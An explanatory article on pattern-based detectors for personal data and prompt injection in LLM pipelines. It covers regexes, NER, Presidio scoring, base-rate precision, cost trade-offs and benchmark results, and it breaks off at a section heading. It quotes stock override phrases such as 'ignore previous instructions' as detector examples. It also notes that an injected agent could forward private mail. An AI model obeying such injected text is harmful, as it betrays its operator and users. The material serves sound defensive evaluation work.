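# Pattern-Based Detectors in LLM Pipelines: Error Rates, Base Rates and Costs

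## What pattern-based detectors do and how their errors are counted

A pattern-based detector is a program that uses the surface form of text to decide whether it contains something the operator wants to find. It may match text against a regular expression (regex), which formally describes a pattern of characters, look for phrases on a list, run an arithmetic check on a number's digits, or use a trained model that labels names and places (named-entity recognition, or NER). Companies that build on large language models (LLMs) use these detectors mainly to find personal data and prompt injections. Personal data, or personally identifiable information (PII), includes names, phone numbers, national identity numbers and anything else that identifies a person, alone or in combination. A prompt injection is text intended to make a model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user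 gave. An injection is indirect when it arrives in a web page, an email or the output of a software tool.

### Where a detector sits and what a flag sets off

An operator can put a detector at any point where an LLM application handles text. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put theirs between the code that assembles a prompt and the client that sends it to the model. Their sample service turns résumés into structured profiles. The detector replaces each name or phone number with a numbered placeholder such as PERSON_1, and the service can restore the real values afterwards. Because the replacement happens before the call, the model provider, application logs and debugging traces receive the placeholder.

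Other products scan text at different points in the pipeline. The rules in Cloudflare's *PII detection* documentation run on incoming prompts, and one example blocks any request containing a credit card number but only logs those containing an email address. Arize, which makes monitoring software, offers an LLM-based check that can cover tool calls and retrieved text as well as the conversation. DataRobot's *PII Leakage* test runs regexes over the answers of an agent, an LLM that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Developers also use detectors to clean training data. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) examines how well Microsoft's open-source toolkit Presidio scrubs personal data from text.

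When a detector flags an item, the system can redact a few characters, block the request, write a log entry or send the item to a person. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* guide recommends logging first, having staff read the flagged prompts, adjusting the settings, and only then blocking.

### How each type decides

A US Social Security number (SSN) has nine digits, usually written in groups of three, two and four. A regex for that shape is `\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b`. `\d{3}` matches exactly three digits, the hyphen matches itself, and `\b` marks a word boundary, so a match cannot begin or end inside a longer run of digits. The software reports every match in the text, including any part number with the same layout as an SSN.

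Extra rules about which Social Security numbers (SSNs) are valid help only a little. According to the Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*, the agency assigns no number that begins with 000, 666 or 900–999, has 00 in the middle or ends in 0000. These rules still allow 898 × 99 × 9,999 numbers, or about 889 million of the billion nine-digit strings, so a random nine-digit string passes almost 90% of the time. SSNs also have no checksum, according to Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)* page. The Social Security Administration tells its own staff that querying its records is the most reliable way to learn whether it ever assigned a number, but a scanner of chat messages cannot query those records.

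Card numbers carry more information, because the issuer chooses the last digit to make the whole number pass a test known as the Luhn algorithm. As Scientific American's *The Math Trick Hidden in Your Credit Card Number* explains, the test doubles every second digit, starting from the second-to-last and moving left, then adds up all the resulting digits and checks whether the total is a multiple of ten. In 4095-2609-9393-4932, a sample number from Presidio's documentation, the undoubled digits add up to 37 and the doubled ones to 53, with each 18 counted as 1 + 8. The total is 90, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail. A number that fails can't be a valid card number, but one random sixteen-digit string in ten passes, because exactly one final digit works for any first fifteen.

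The simplest detector for prompt injection is a keyword rule. The program converts the text to lower case, searches for each phrase on a list and flags the message if it finds one. A rule for "ignore previous instructions" catches that phrase but misses "ignore all previous instructions", which Cloudflare uses in its example of a clearly malicious prompt. A regex that allows extra words in between would catch the second phrase but still miss "disregard what you were told earlier". The keyword rule and the regex would both flag a security newsletter that quotes the phrase as a warning, because the quoted text has the same characters as a real attack.

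Names have no fixed format, so detectors use NER to find them. An NER model splits a sentence into words and punctuation marks, uses each one and its neighbours to predict whether it is part of the name of a person, place or organisation, and joins adjacent pieces into a span. It can find names that are not on any list. In Yashwant and colleagues' synthetic résumés, the regex design let a referee's name, "Greta Fontaine", through to the LLM, but the designs with NER caught it. Their NER model, from the open-source library spaCy, also made errors. It tagged "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person and sometimes extended a name past a line break into the address below. They fixed these errors by hand, with a list of words to ignore and a rule that cuts every name off at the end of its line.

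Presidio combines these methods. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* documentation describes a registry of "recognizers", each responsible for one or more types of data, and a language engine (spaCy by default) that splits up the text and runs NER. Each finding consists of a type, a start and end position, and a score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* gives the method for every type: pattern and checksum for a card, pattern and context words for an SSN. The source code in Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* shows the order of work. All recognizers run first, then nearby context words raise some scores, then the program removes duplicates, and last it drops every finding below a threshold. Microsoft's *The Presidio-analyzer decision process* traces one sentence, in which a man gives his name, card number and phone number, through these steps:

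| Text found | Recognizer | First score | What the trace records | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4095-2609-9393-4932 | Card pattern | 0.3 | Checksum passed; "credit" nearby | 1.0 |
| Bart Simpson | spaCy NER | 0.85 | No change | 0.85 |
| 425 8829090 | US phone pattern | 0.5 | "phone" nearby | 0.85 |

*Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on filtering payment data, calls these scores heuristic weights, which the recognizers assign. They are not probabilities, though they look like them. For SSNs, Presidio's programmers gave 0.5 to nine digits with separators and 0.05 to nine digits without any. They also listed sample numbers to reject, such as 123-45-6789, but the code has no general rule against numbers that begin with 9, which the government never assigns. At the default threshold of zero, a bare nine-digit order number can be returned as both a possible SSN and a possible US passport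 number, because Presidio discards an overlapping finding only if it has the same type. Yashwant and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. A bare nine-digit string would score exactly 0.4 if it got a context boost as large as the one for the phone number above.

A checksum can raise the score of a wrong match. In a bug report on Lightrun's *Mismatched scores returned from AnalyzerEngine* page, a user gave Presidio the sentence "You can call my phone 907-882-3534". Presidio identified the number as a phone number with a score of 0.75 and as a British National Health Service (NHS) number with a score of 1.0. The ten digits happen to satisfy the NHS checksum because their weighted sum is 297, a multiple of 11. Microsoft acknowledges the general problem in its answers to users, noting that a driver's licence number could be any nine-digit number. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2025), whose teams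 have used Presidio alongside LLMs, also warns that Presidio may miss or misidentify data.

Developers train a learned classifier on labelled examples, and it gives a whole text one score. Cloudflare's injection detector, for example, gives the entire prompt a number from 1 to 99, where low numbers mean a likely attack. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that no keyword rule anticipates. But the score does not show which words caused it, so the system cannot cut them out and a reviewer has to work out the reason for the score. Harmless text that resembles an attack can still cause a false alarm, and Cloudflare gives the example of a creative writing request.

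### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose a company scans 1,000 messages to a support chatbot, and 20 of them contain a customer's SSN. The detector flags 45 messages.

| | Message contains an SSN | Message contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 18 hits (true positives) | 27 false alarms (false positives) |
| Detector passes it | 2 misses (false negatives) | 953 correct passes (true negatives) |

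The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are real | 18 / 45 = 40% |
| Recall | Share of real cases that the detector flags | 18 / 20 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless messages that the detector flags | 27 / 980 = 2.8% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.55 |

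So a detector with a false-positive rate under 3% can still be wrong in most of its flags. Precision depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of messages that contain an SSN. It falls as the base rate falls.

Most detectors have a threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the company raises it and the detector now flags 20 messages, 14 of which contain real SSNs. Precision rises to 70%, recall drops to 70%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.6%. F1 improves from 0.55 to 0.70, but six SSNs now get through instead of two. F1 equals twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses, so a false alarm and a miss lower it equally. A company that fears leaks more than interruptions has reason to keep the original setting, despite its lower F1.

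Cloudflare lets its customers choose the threshold. Blocking every prompt that scores below 50 stops more attacks than blocking only those below 20, but it also stops more legitimate requests. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) first sets several target false-positive rates between 0.025% and 0.5% for each category of data, then finds the thresholds that produce them on a set of chatbot conversations, and picks the threshold with the best F1 on a validation sample.

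### What gets counted

The example counted messages, but an evaluator could instead count character spans, distinct values, documents or whole tasks, and the same output would get a different score. These scores can differ widely. Yashwant and colleagues tested a regex design on 100 synthetic résumés, each with nine scored values. The regexes missed only the referee's name in each résumé, so the design caught 88.9% of the personal data when counted by value but leaked something from every document.

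Their rule for a leak is strict in another way, because a value counts as leaked if it still appears anywhere in the redacted text, even if two of its three occurrences were removed. Arize and DataRobot count whole records or answers, and one finding is enough to flag the record or fail the answer. That works for an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the detector found one value out of ten or all ten.

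For agents, it often makes sense to count errors per task. A detector that checks every tool output and halts the agent at the first flag will stop 43% of harmless tasks with twenty outputs if its false-positive rate is 2.8% per output and its errors are independent.

A false-positive rate can be calculated only for units whose harmless cases can be counted, such as messages or documents. Spans have no obvious total, since almost any stretch of characters could have been a wrong finding. Evaluations of spans therefore tend to report precision, recall and F1, which depend on the rule for counting a span as correct. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* and *PIIBench* (2026) use exact matching, which requires the same type, start and end as the human or reference label. Partial matching accepts any overlap. If a detector finds all ten labelled addresses but leaves off the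 flat number in four, partial matching gives an F1 of 1.0. Exact matching gives 0.6, because each shortened address counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

Neither exact matching nor overlap matching is right for every purpose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) prefers overlap because boundaries are often ambiguous. In "South Brandytown, PA", for example, the state abbreviation may or may not belong to the place name. The paper also acknowledges that its scores are an optimistic upper bound for redaction, where any characters outside the detected span stay in the text. Scores are not directly comparable when one comparison mixes the rules. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) scores OpenAI's detector by exact position and a competing baseline model by any overlap, which gives the baseline the easier test.

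Error counts also depend on whether a detection must have the correct type. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* scores Presidio twice, once requiring the correct type and once accepting any type as long as the program masks the data. A phone number masked as an NHS number fails the first test but passes the second, which is the one that matters to the phone's owner.

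The choice of cases and labels can change a score further. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports an F1 of 98.71% for its redaction system on the eleven data types that Presidio also covers, and 97.42% on the queries for which it has complete records of each processing stage. It also reports a per-query leak rate of zero, which is compatible with an F1 below 100% because false alarms also lower F1. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, recall on one public dataset was up to 69 percentage points lower under the dataset's original labels than under the paper's own, with the same texts and model outputs. *REDACT* (2026) warns that an overall F1 can hide misses on the most sensitive types of data.

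### What each error costs

When a detector misses personal data, the data leaks to the model provider and into logs and traces. Yashwant and colleagues note that somebody must protect and eventually delete each copy. When a detector misses an injection, the attacker's text reaches the model, which may follow it. The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot may give a bad answer, while an agent with access to a mailbox may forward private messages.

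The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to a flag. Redaction removes context that the model needed. If "pallet jack" is redacted, for example, the model cannot list it among a warehouse worker's skills. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that generic detectors mistake mathematical notation for sensitive identifiers and remove the mathematics that makes a tutoring transcript worth keeping. Blocking does more harm, because a user loses a request or an agent stops halfway through a task. Cloudflare advises against blocking on any detected category of personal data, since names, dates and places are common in ordinary conversation. If a person checks every flag, false alarms take up that person's time. At two minutes each, the 45 flags in the example take 90 minutes to check, and 54 of those minutes go to harmless messages.

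False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. Users complain about blocked requests, and reviewers see harmless items in the queue, but a miss leaves no entry in the log. Microsoft cautions that Presidio's traces show why the program detected something, never why it failed to. Cloudflare tells customers to adjust the threshold if they find attacks getting through, but customers have to find those attacks without the help of a log of flagged prompts.

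## Calculations: how rarity and cost decide whether a detector helps

### Precision from three numbers

Anyone who knows a detector's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate of the text it scans can calculate its precision without checking a single flag. Write p for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of N inputs, pN are real cases, and the detector flags a share R of them. The other (1 − p)N inputs are harmless, and the detector flags a share F of those. Precision is the real flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

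precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. It is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of real cases with the number of harmless ones. Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives:

odds that a flag is real = p/(1 − p) × R/F

In the example of 1,000 support messages, 20 contained a Social Security number, so the odds that a message contained one were 20 to 980 before scanning. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%, the detector was about 33 times as likely to flag a message with a Social Security number as one without. Multiplying the initial odds by 33 gives odds of 2 to 3 that a flagged message contained one, which matches the 18 hits and 27 false alarms.

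The ratio R/F depends on the detector, its threshold and the kind of text, while the prior odds depend only on the traffic, so a precision figure from one collection of text cannot be carried over to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) tested this on financial data, where they could, unusually, check their detector's findings against official records. The detector flagged sudden moves in the price of US stock-index futures as signs of an economic announcement. On 140 dates from the Federal Reserve's calendar, all with real announcements, its precision was 100%. On 200 first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a jobs report, it was 91%. On 1,569 business days around the middle of the month, about a tenth of which had an inflation report, it was 18%.

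Bayes' rule gave 17.7% for the mid-month days, where the average of the two high figures would have suggested 95.5%. Huang and colleagues calculated the 17.7% using the recall they had measured on those same days, so it was not a blind prediction, but it shows how poor a guide the high figures were. A detector that flagged every date would also have scored 100% on the Federal Reserve's calendar, because that calendar contained no harmless dates to flag by mistake. This detector flagged about 36% of pure noise. It compared two-minute price moves with a threshold of ten standard deviations of one-second moves, which made the threshold less strict than it sounded.

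### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

The same problem arose earlier in computer security. In 2000, Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, which is the fallacy in the title.

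He then imagined a small office network with a few dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The network produces a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall is 70%, that share drops to 58%. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect recall.

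Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 meant about 100 false alarms a day. One person could check that many, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would if they found at most two real intrusions a day. Studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false, though he noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

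Axelsson also compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including every detector that flagged unusual behaviour against a statistical model of normal use. The best signature-based detector, which looked for known attack patterns much as a regex or keyword rule does, came close to meeting the requirement. But the recall of signature-based detectors fell sharply on new attacks. Axelsson suspected that their false-positive rates held steady only because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

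### A million inputs a day

Suppose an LLM service receives a million inputs a day and one in 10,000 is a prompt injection. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the 100 injections, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is therefore 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%. If each flag takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 336 hours, which is a full working day for 42 people. That is almost four hours for each injection found.

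Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be 1% if the detector caught all 100 injections. Lowering the false-positive rate improves precision much more, as the table shows with recall held at 90%.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 |
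| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 3,300 |

The last row may be closer to personal data in support tickets, where customers often give a name, phone number or address. The same error rates give a precision of 91% here. Review takes ten times as long, but almost all of that time goes to real findings, which a company would in practice redact automatically. The company's main problem is the 10,000 tickets a day in which the detector misses personal data. Recall matters more than the false-positive rate when the target is common, but less when it is rare.

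Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, did this calculation for two learned classifiers that they had trained themselves. They took the error rates from their test set and varied the number of harmless inputs per injection:

| Harmless inputs per injection | Precision, DeBERTa-v3 | Precision, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
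| 999 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

Each column follows from a single value of R/F, about 75 for DeBERTa-v3 and 39 for DistilBERT. At the example's base rate of one in 10,000, precision would be 0.7% for DeBERTa-v3 and 0.4% for DistilBERT. On the test set itself, where 53% of the prompts are injections, a ratio of 75 gives a precision of almost 99%. The F1 scores on that set, 0.988 and 0.983, differ by only half a percentage point, even though DistilBERT produces about twice as many false alarms for each injection it catches.

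### When blocking beats doing nothing

Low precision does not by itself make a detector useless. Whether it is worth having also depends on what the errors cost. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. A company with no detector pays pM per input on average, because every attack gets through. A company that blocks every flagged input pays p(1 − R)M for the attacks it misses and (1 − p)FA for the harmless inputs it blocks. The second sum is smaller than pM when pRM is greater than (1 − p)FA, or:

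R/F > (1 − p)/p × A/M

Blocking beats doing nothing only if R/F exceeds the odds against an attack multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. This rule assumes that blocking an attack prevents all of its damage and that running the detector is free.

In the million-input example, R/F is 90 and the odds against an attack are 9,999 to 1, so blocking lowers the total cost only if a miss costs more than 111 times as much as a false alarm. The next table shows three sets of costs.

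| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Doing nothing, per day | Blocking, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1 | $100,000 | $19,999 |
| $100 | $1 | $10,000 | $10,999 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $100,000 | $109,990 |

At the top prices, the detector saves about $80,000 a day even though 99% of its flags are wrong. If a miss costs a tenth as much, or a false alarm ten times as much, the company does better without the detector. At a base rate of 10%, blocking would save money even if a miss cost only a fifth as much as a false alarm.

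Axelsson regarded an alarm with 2% precision as worthless, but he was thinking of a person who has to respond to each one. An automatic block works equally well after 10,000 false alarms, whereas a reviewer tires and becomes less reliable. If reviewers let through half of the real attacks in their queue, R in the rule falls from 90% to 45%, and a miss must cost 222 times as much as a false alarm to justify the system. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

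An operator can also treat every input as an attack. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, included this choice in a formula for the expected cost per input. In the notation used here, with costs measured in false alarms and C standing for M/A, it is:

min{C(1 − R)p, (1 − F)(1 − p)} + min{CRp, F(1 − p)}

The left-hand term covers inputs without an alarm, and the right-hand term covers inputs with one. In each case the operator either ignores the input or responds to it, whichever costs less. Ulvila and Gaffney modelled a detector on one from a 1998 US military test and made a miss 500 times as costly as a false alarm. They found that the operator should ignore all alarms if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion. Above about one in 140, the operator should treat every session as an intrusion, because the detector misses too many intrusions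 for the operator to safely ignore sessions without an alarm. Between those limits, the operator should respond only to sessions that raise an alarm.

The military test had 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions, a rate between the limits. The best setting there had a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0.015%. Only about a quarter of its alarms would be real, but the expected cost per session, measured in false alarms, falls from 0.033 without the detector to 0.009 with it.

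The same reasoning helps to choose a threshold. In the example of the support messages, the lower threshold produces four more hits and 21 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 5.25 times as much as a false alarm. If a detector's scores were probabilities, the operator could block everything scoring above A / (A + M), where A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. Presidio's scores are heuristic, so its users have to count errors at each threshold instead.

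### Putting the two costs in one unit

The rule needs only the ratio of the costs, but even the ratio is hard to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney define the cost of a false alarm as the responder's time plus the slower service users get during the investigation. The cost of a miss includes the damage an intruder does before anyone notices and the cost of restoring the system. For critical systems, it could include a missile launch or a power cut. They note that companies rarely share such figures and advise each organisation to work out its own costs instead of relying on industry surveys.

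*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes expressing labour, computing resources and attack damage in dollars, so that evaluators can compare detectors by total cost. This works best for labour, which has a wage. It's much harder to price the harm when a customer's medical history ends up in a provider's logs. The customer bears most of that harm, while the company pays for the false alarms, so a company that counts only its own expenses will set M too low.

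For injections, M, the average cost of a miss, covers very different outcomes. Shire and Kim point out that an attack that gets past the detector may still fail, because the model may not follow the injected instructions. If the model follows one injection in ten, M is a tenth of the damage from a successful attack, which is enough to reverse the answer in the table of prices. M can also depend on a handful of disasters that have not happened yet and cannot be estimated from past incidents.

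*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes another hazard, economically incoherent cost tables. For example, a table might assign a higher cost to blocking an input than to letting it through, both for attacks and for harmless inputs. Blocking would then be the worse choice whatever the detector reports.

### When one task has many scans

If an agent halts at the first flag and errors are independent, the chance that a false alarm stops a task with n harmless tool outputs is 1 − (1 − F)^n, where F is the false-positive rate per output. A rate of 1% stops 10% of harmless tasks with ten outputs, 39% with fifty and 63% with a hundred. To stop no more than 1% of harmless tasks with twenty outputs, a detector needs a rate of at most about 0.05%.

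*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured this on harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. ProtectAI v2, a learned classifier, flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% and would have stopped 59.8%, and Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% and would have stopped 3.1%. Assuming three independent outputs per task, the formula gives 66%, 65% and 2.7%, which is roughly right. Its estimates for ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard are almost equal, but the measured task rates differ by nine points. PIGuard's errors may cluster in fewer tasks, although the 95% intervals for the two detectors overlap.

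False alarms add up in the same way when an operator runs several detectors on one text and acts if any of them flags it. Two independent detectors, each with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, together have a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so the ratio R/F falls from 90 to 50. Each extra data type that a customer switches on in Presidio also adds its own false alarms.

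### What a second check adds

An operator can instead require two detectors to agree. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, came to this idea after their own tool failed. They were building a red-teaming system, which attacks AI products to find their weaknesses. It reported many successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The scorer had counted these as successes because they contained the string it was searching for.

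Such scorers check for an agreeable opening or the first line of a numbered list, and harmless replies often contain both. Noumi and colleagues assume, rather than measure, a recall of about 0.9 and a false-positive rate of about 0.3. If 5% of attacks succeed, the odds that a reported jailbreak is real are 1/19 × 0.9/0.3, or 3/19. Precision is then about 0.14, so about six out of seven reported jailbreaks would be false.

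Now suppose that a second model, the judge, reads only the responses that the scorer flagged. It has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and its errors are independent of the scorer's. A response counts as a jailbreak only if both models flag it, so the two values of R/F multiply to give 3 × 8.5 = 25.5, and precision rises to 0.57. Out of 1,000 attacks, the scorer flags 45 real successes and 285 failures, and the judge also flags about 38 of those successes and 29 of those failures. People have 67 responses to read instead of 330, but the pipeline makes 330 calls to the judge and misses seven more successes.

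The gain shrinks if both stages make mistakes on the same texts. Suppose the judge repeats the scorer's verdict on half of the responses and decides independently on the rest. It then keeps 157 of the false successes, and precision is only 0.21. A judge that always repeats the scorer only adds delay. Noumi and colleagues warn that the stages tend to share mistakes when they use the same family of models with different prompts. They recommend a judge from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the model cannot fake. A keyword rule followed by a learned injection classifier may not be different enough, since Shire and Kim found that both kinds often flag harmless text about security.

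A second check also lowers recall, which matters when misses are expensive. Adding an equally good and independent judge to the million-input example would cut false alarms from 9,999 to 1,000 and review time from 336 hours to 36, but it would raise missed injections from 10 to about 23. Precision would still be only 7%. At $1,000 a miss and $1 a false alarm, the daily cost would rise from $19,999 to about $24,500. The second check saves money only if a miss costs less than about 670 times as much as a false alarm.

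Noumi and colleagues found another source of misses in PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool. When PyRIT could not score a response, for instance because the provider had blocked it, it recorded the attack as a failure. They expect successful attacks to go unscored more often than unsuccessful ones, since providers tend to block the worst responses. If 30% of successes and 10% of failures went unscored, the scorer's R/F would fall from 3 to 2.3, and the product under test would look safer than it is. They recommend reporting unscored attacks separately.

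### How many harmless samples a low rate requires

The false-alarm rates required by these calculations, 0.1% or less, are hard to demonstrate. Suppose a tester runs a detector on n harmless texts and gets no false alarms. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The tester therefore needs about 3,000 harmless texts to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,740 texts, and two raise it to about 6,300. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 texts without a false alarm.

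The test set in Shire and Kim's benchmark has 1,848 harmless prompts. Even a result with no false positives would show only that the false-positive rate is below 0.16%. They report a rate of 1.24% for DeBERTa-v3, with a 95% interval from 0.70% to 1.62%. With 999 harmless inputs per injection and a recall of about 99%, precision would be 12% at the low end of that interval and 6% at the high end, so sampling error alone makes the precision uncertain by a factor of two.

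The samples also need to be independent and to come from the traffic that the detector will scan. A tester learns little more from ten paraphrases of one harmless prompt than from the original. Shire and Kim's 1,848 harmless prompts are all machine paraphrases of texts from public collections or templates, so they may provide less information than 1,848 independent prompts would.

### Base rates and error rates outside the test set

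Almost every base rate used in these arguments is a guess. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective and left measuring them to future work. Ulvila and Gaffney took theirs from a simulated network where the testers had chosen how many attacks to launch. Shire and Kim call a ratio of 999 harmless inputs per injection realistic but did not measure it, and *Agentic Security* also assumes its 5% success rate. Scans of web pages and other real text have since produced some measured rates, but an operator needs the rate for its own traffic.

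A company cannot work out the base rate by counting flags if the target is rare. The share of inputs flagged, q, equals pR + (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p = (q − F) / (R − F). In the million-input example, q is 1.0089% and F is 1%, so nearly all of the flags are false positives. If the company believed that F was 0.99%, it would estimate about twice as many injections as there are, and if it believed that F was 1.01%, its estimate would be below zero. To find the base rate, someone has to read a sample of inputs, including ones that the detector passed. At one injection in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 10,000 would contain one on average.

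Recall and the false-positive rate can also change when the type of text changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on which of four language models it monitored. Because the threshold was set using 200 prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. The excess above that came from the difference between curated and real prompts.

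Setting MTK's threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% but lowered recall. On Llama-2, the average share of attacks detected fell from 96.5% to 57%. The original recall and the intended 5% false-positive rate would give an R/F of 19, but on real prompts it was about 4 with the original threshold and 11 with the new one. Recall also depended heavily on the kind of attack. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, it increased from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

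Changing the kind of document can have an even larger effect. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. If its recall were 90% on both, its R/F would be 180 on the web pages and 3 on the tool outputs.

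## Benchmark tests of personal-data detectors

A benchmark for personal-data detectors is a collection of texts in which people or programs have marked the names, numbers and other items that a detector should find. Presidio caught 100% of the personal data in one benchmark and had an F1 below 0.14 on another. The two tests used much the same version of the tool but very different texts, data types and scoring rules.

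### Perfect scores on synthetic résumés

Yashwant and colleagues tested four redaction designs on 100 synthetic résumés, which contained 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms, such as skills and employers, to keep.

| Design | Personal values caught | Business terms kept | Median time per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regexes only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
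| Presidio for names, regexes for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's NER for names, regexes for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The median LLM call in their traces took 9,120 milliseconds, so even Presidio would add only 0.4% to the wait.

The regexes missed the referee's name in every résumé because they cannot recognise names. All four designs shared a rule that catches the subject's first and last names, which are two of the nine scored values. The service already knows whose résumé it is handling, so the program searches the text for that person's full name and each part of it. Without this rule, the regexes would have caught six of the nine values, or 67%.

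The rule also made the test easier for the NER model, which only had to find the referee. The program that wrote the résumés chose each referee from a list of five names and always put the name in the same place. Catching 100 referees therefore shows only that the model recognises five names in one layout. A model that misses 45% of names would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

The perfect score on business terms depended on a hand-made list that stopped the model from masking "jack" in "pallet jack". The program leaves any detected name unmasked if it contains a listed word, so the name of a referee called Jack would reach the LLM. Yashwant and colleagues limit their claim to this collection and expect every design to miss some personal data in messier text.

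### Low scores on broader tests

*REDACT* is much broader, with 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages and 51 types of personal data. It tests five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. Besides Presidio, these include GLiNER, a model that looks for any type of data described to it in words, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model trained to label eight broad categories. The other two detectors are general-purpose LLMs prompted to list the personal data in each record.

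| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | Recall on the most sensitive types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive types include religion, sexual orientation, medical information, criminal offences and date of birth. Presidio did better on the least sensitive types, such as cities and job titles, but found only 23% of them.

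The form of a mention also mattered. Presidio found 23% of complete mentions, such as "John Smith", but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio's recall on obfuscated mentions was 7%, but that figure is harder to interpret because the category includes both text garbled by scanning errors, where a miss exposes personal data, and masks such as "[NAME]", where somebody has already removed the data.

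*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* reports that Presidio had a recall of 0.747 but a precision of 0.254 on real conversations from a maths tutoring service, so about three in four of its flags were wrong. On *PIIBench*, which combines ten public datasets, Presidio's F1 was 0.139, the highest of the eight detectors tested, seven of which were trained NER models.

### Types of data without a rule

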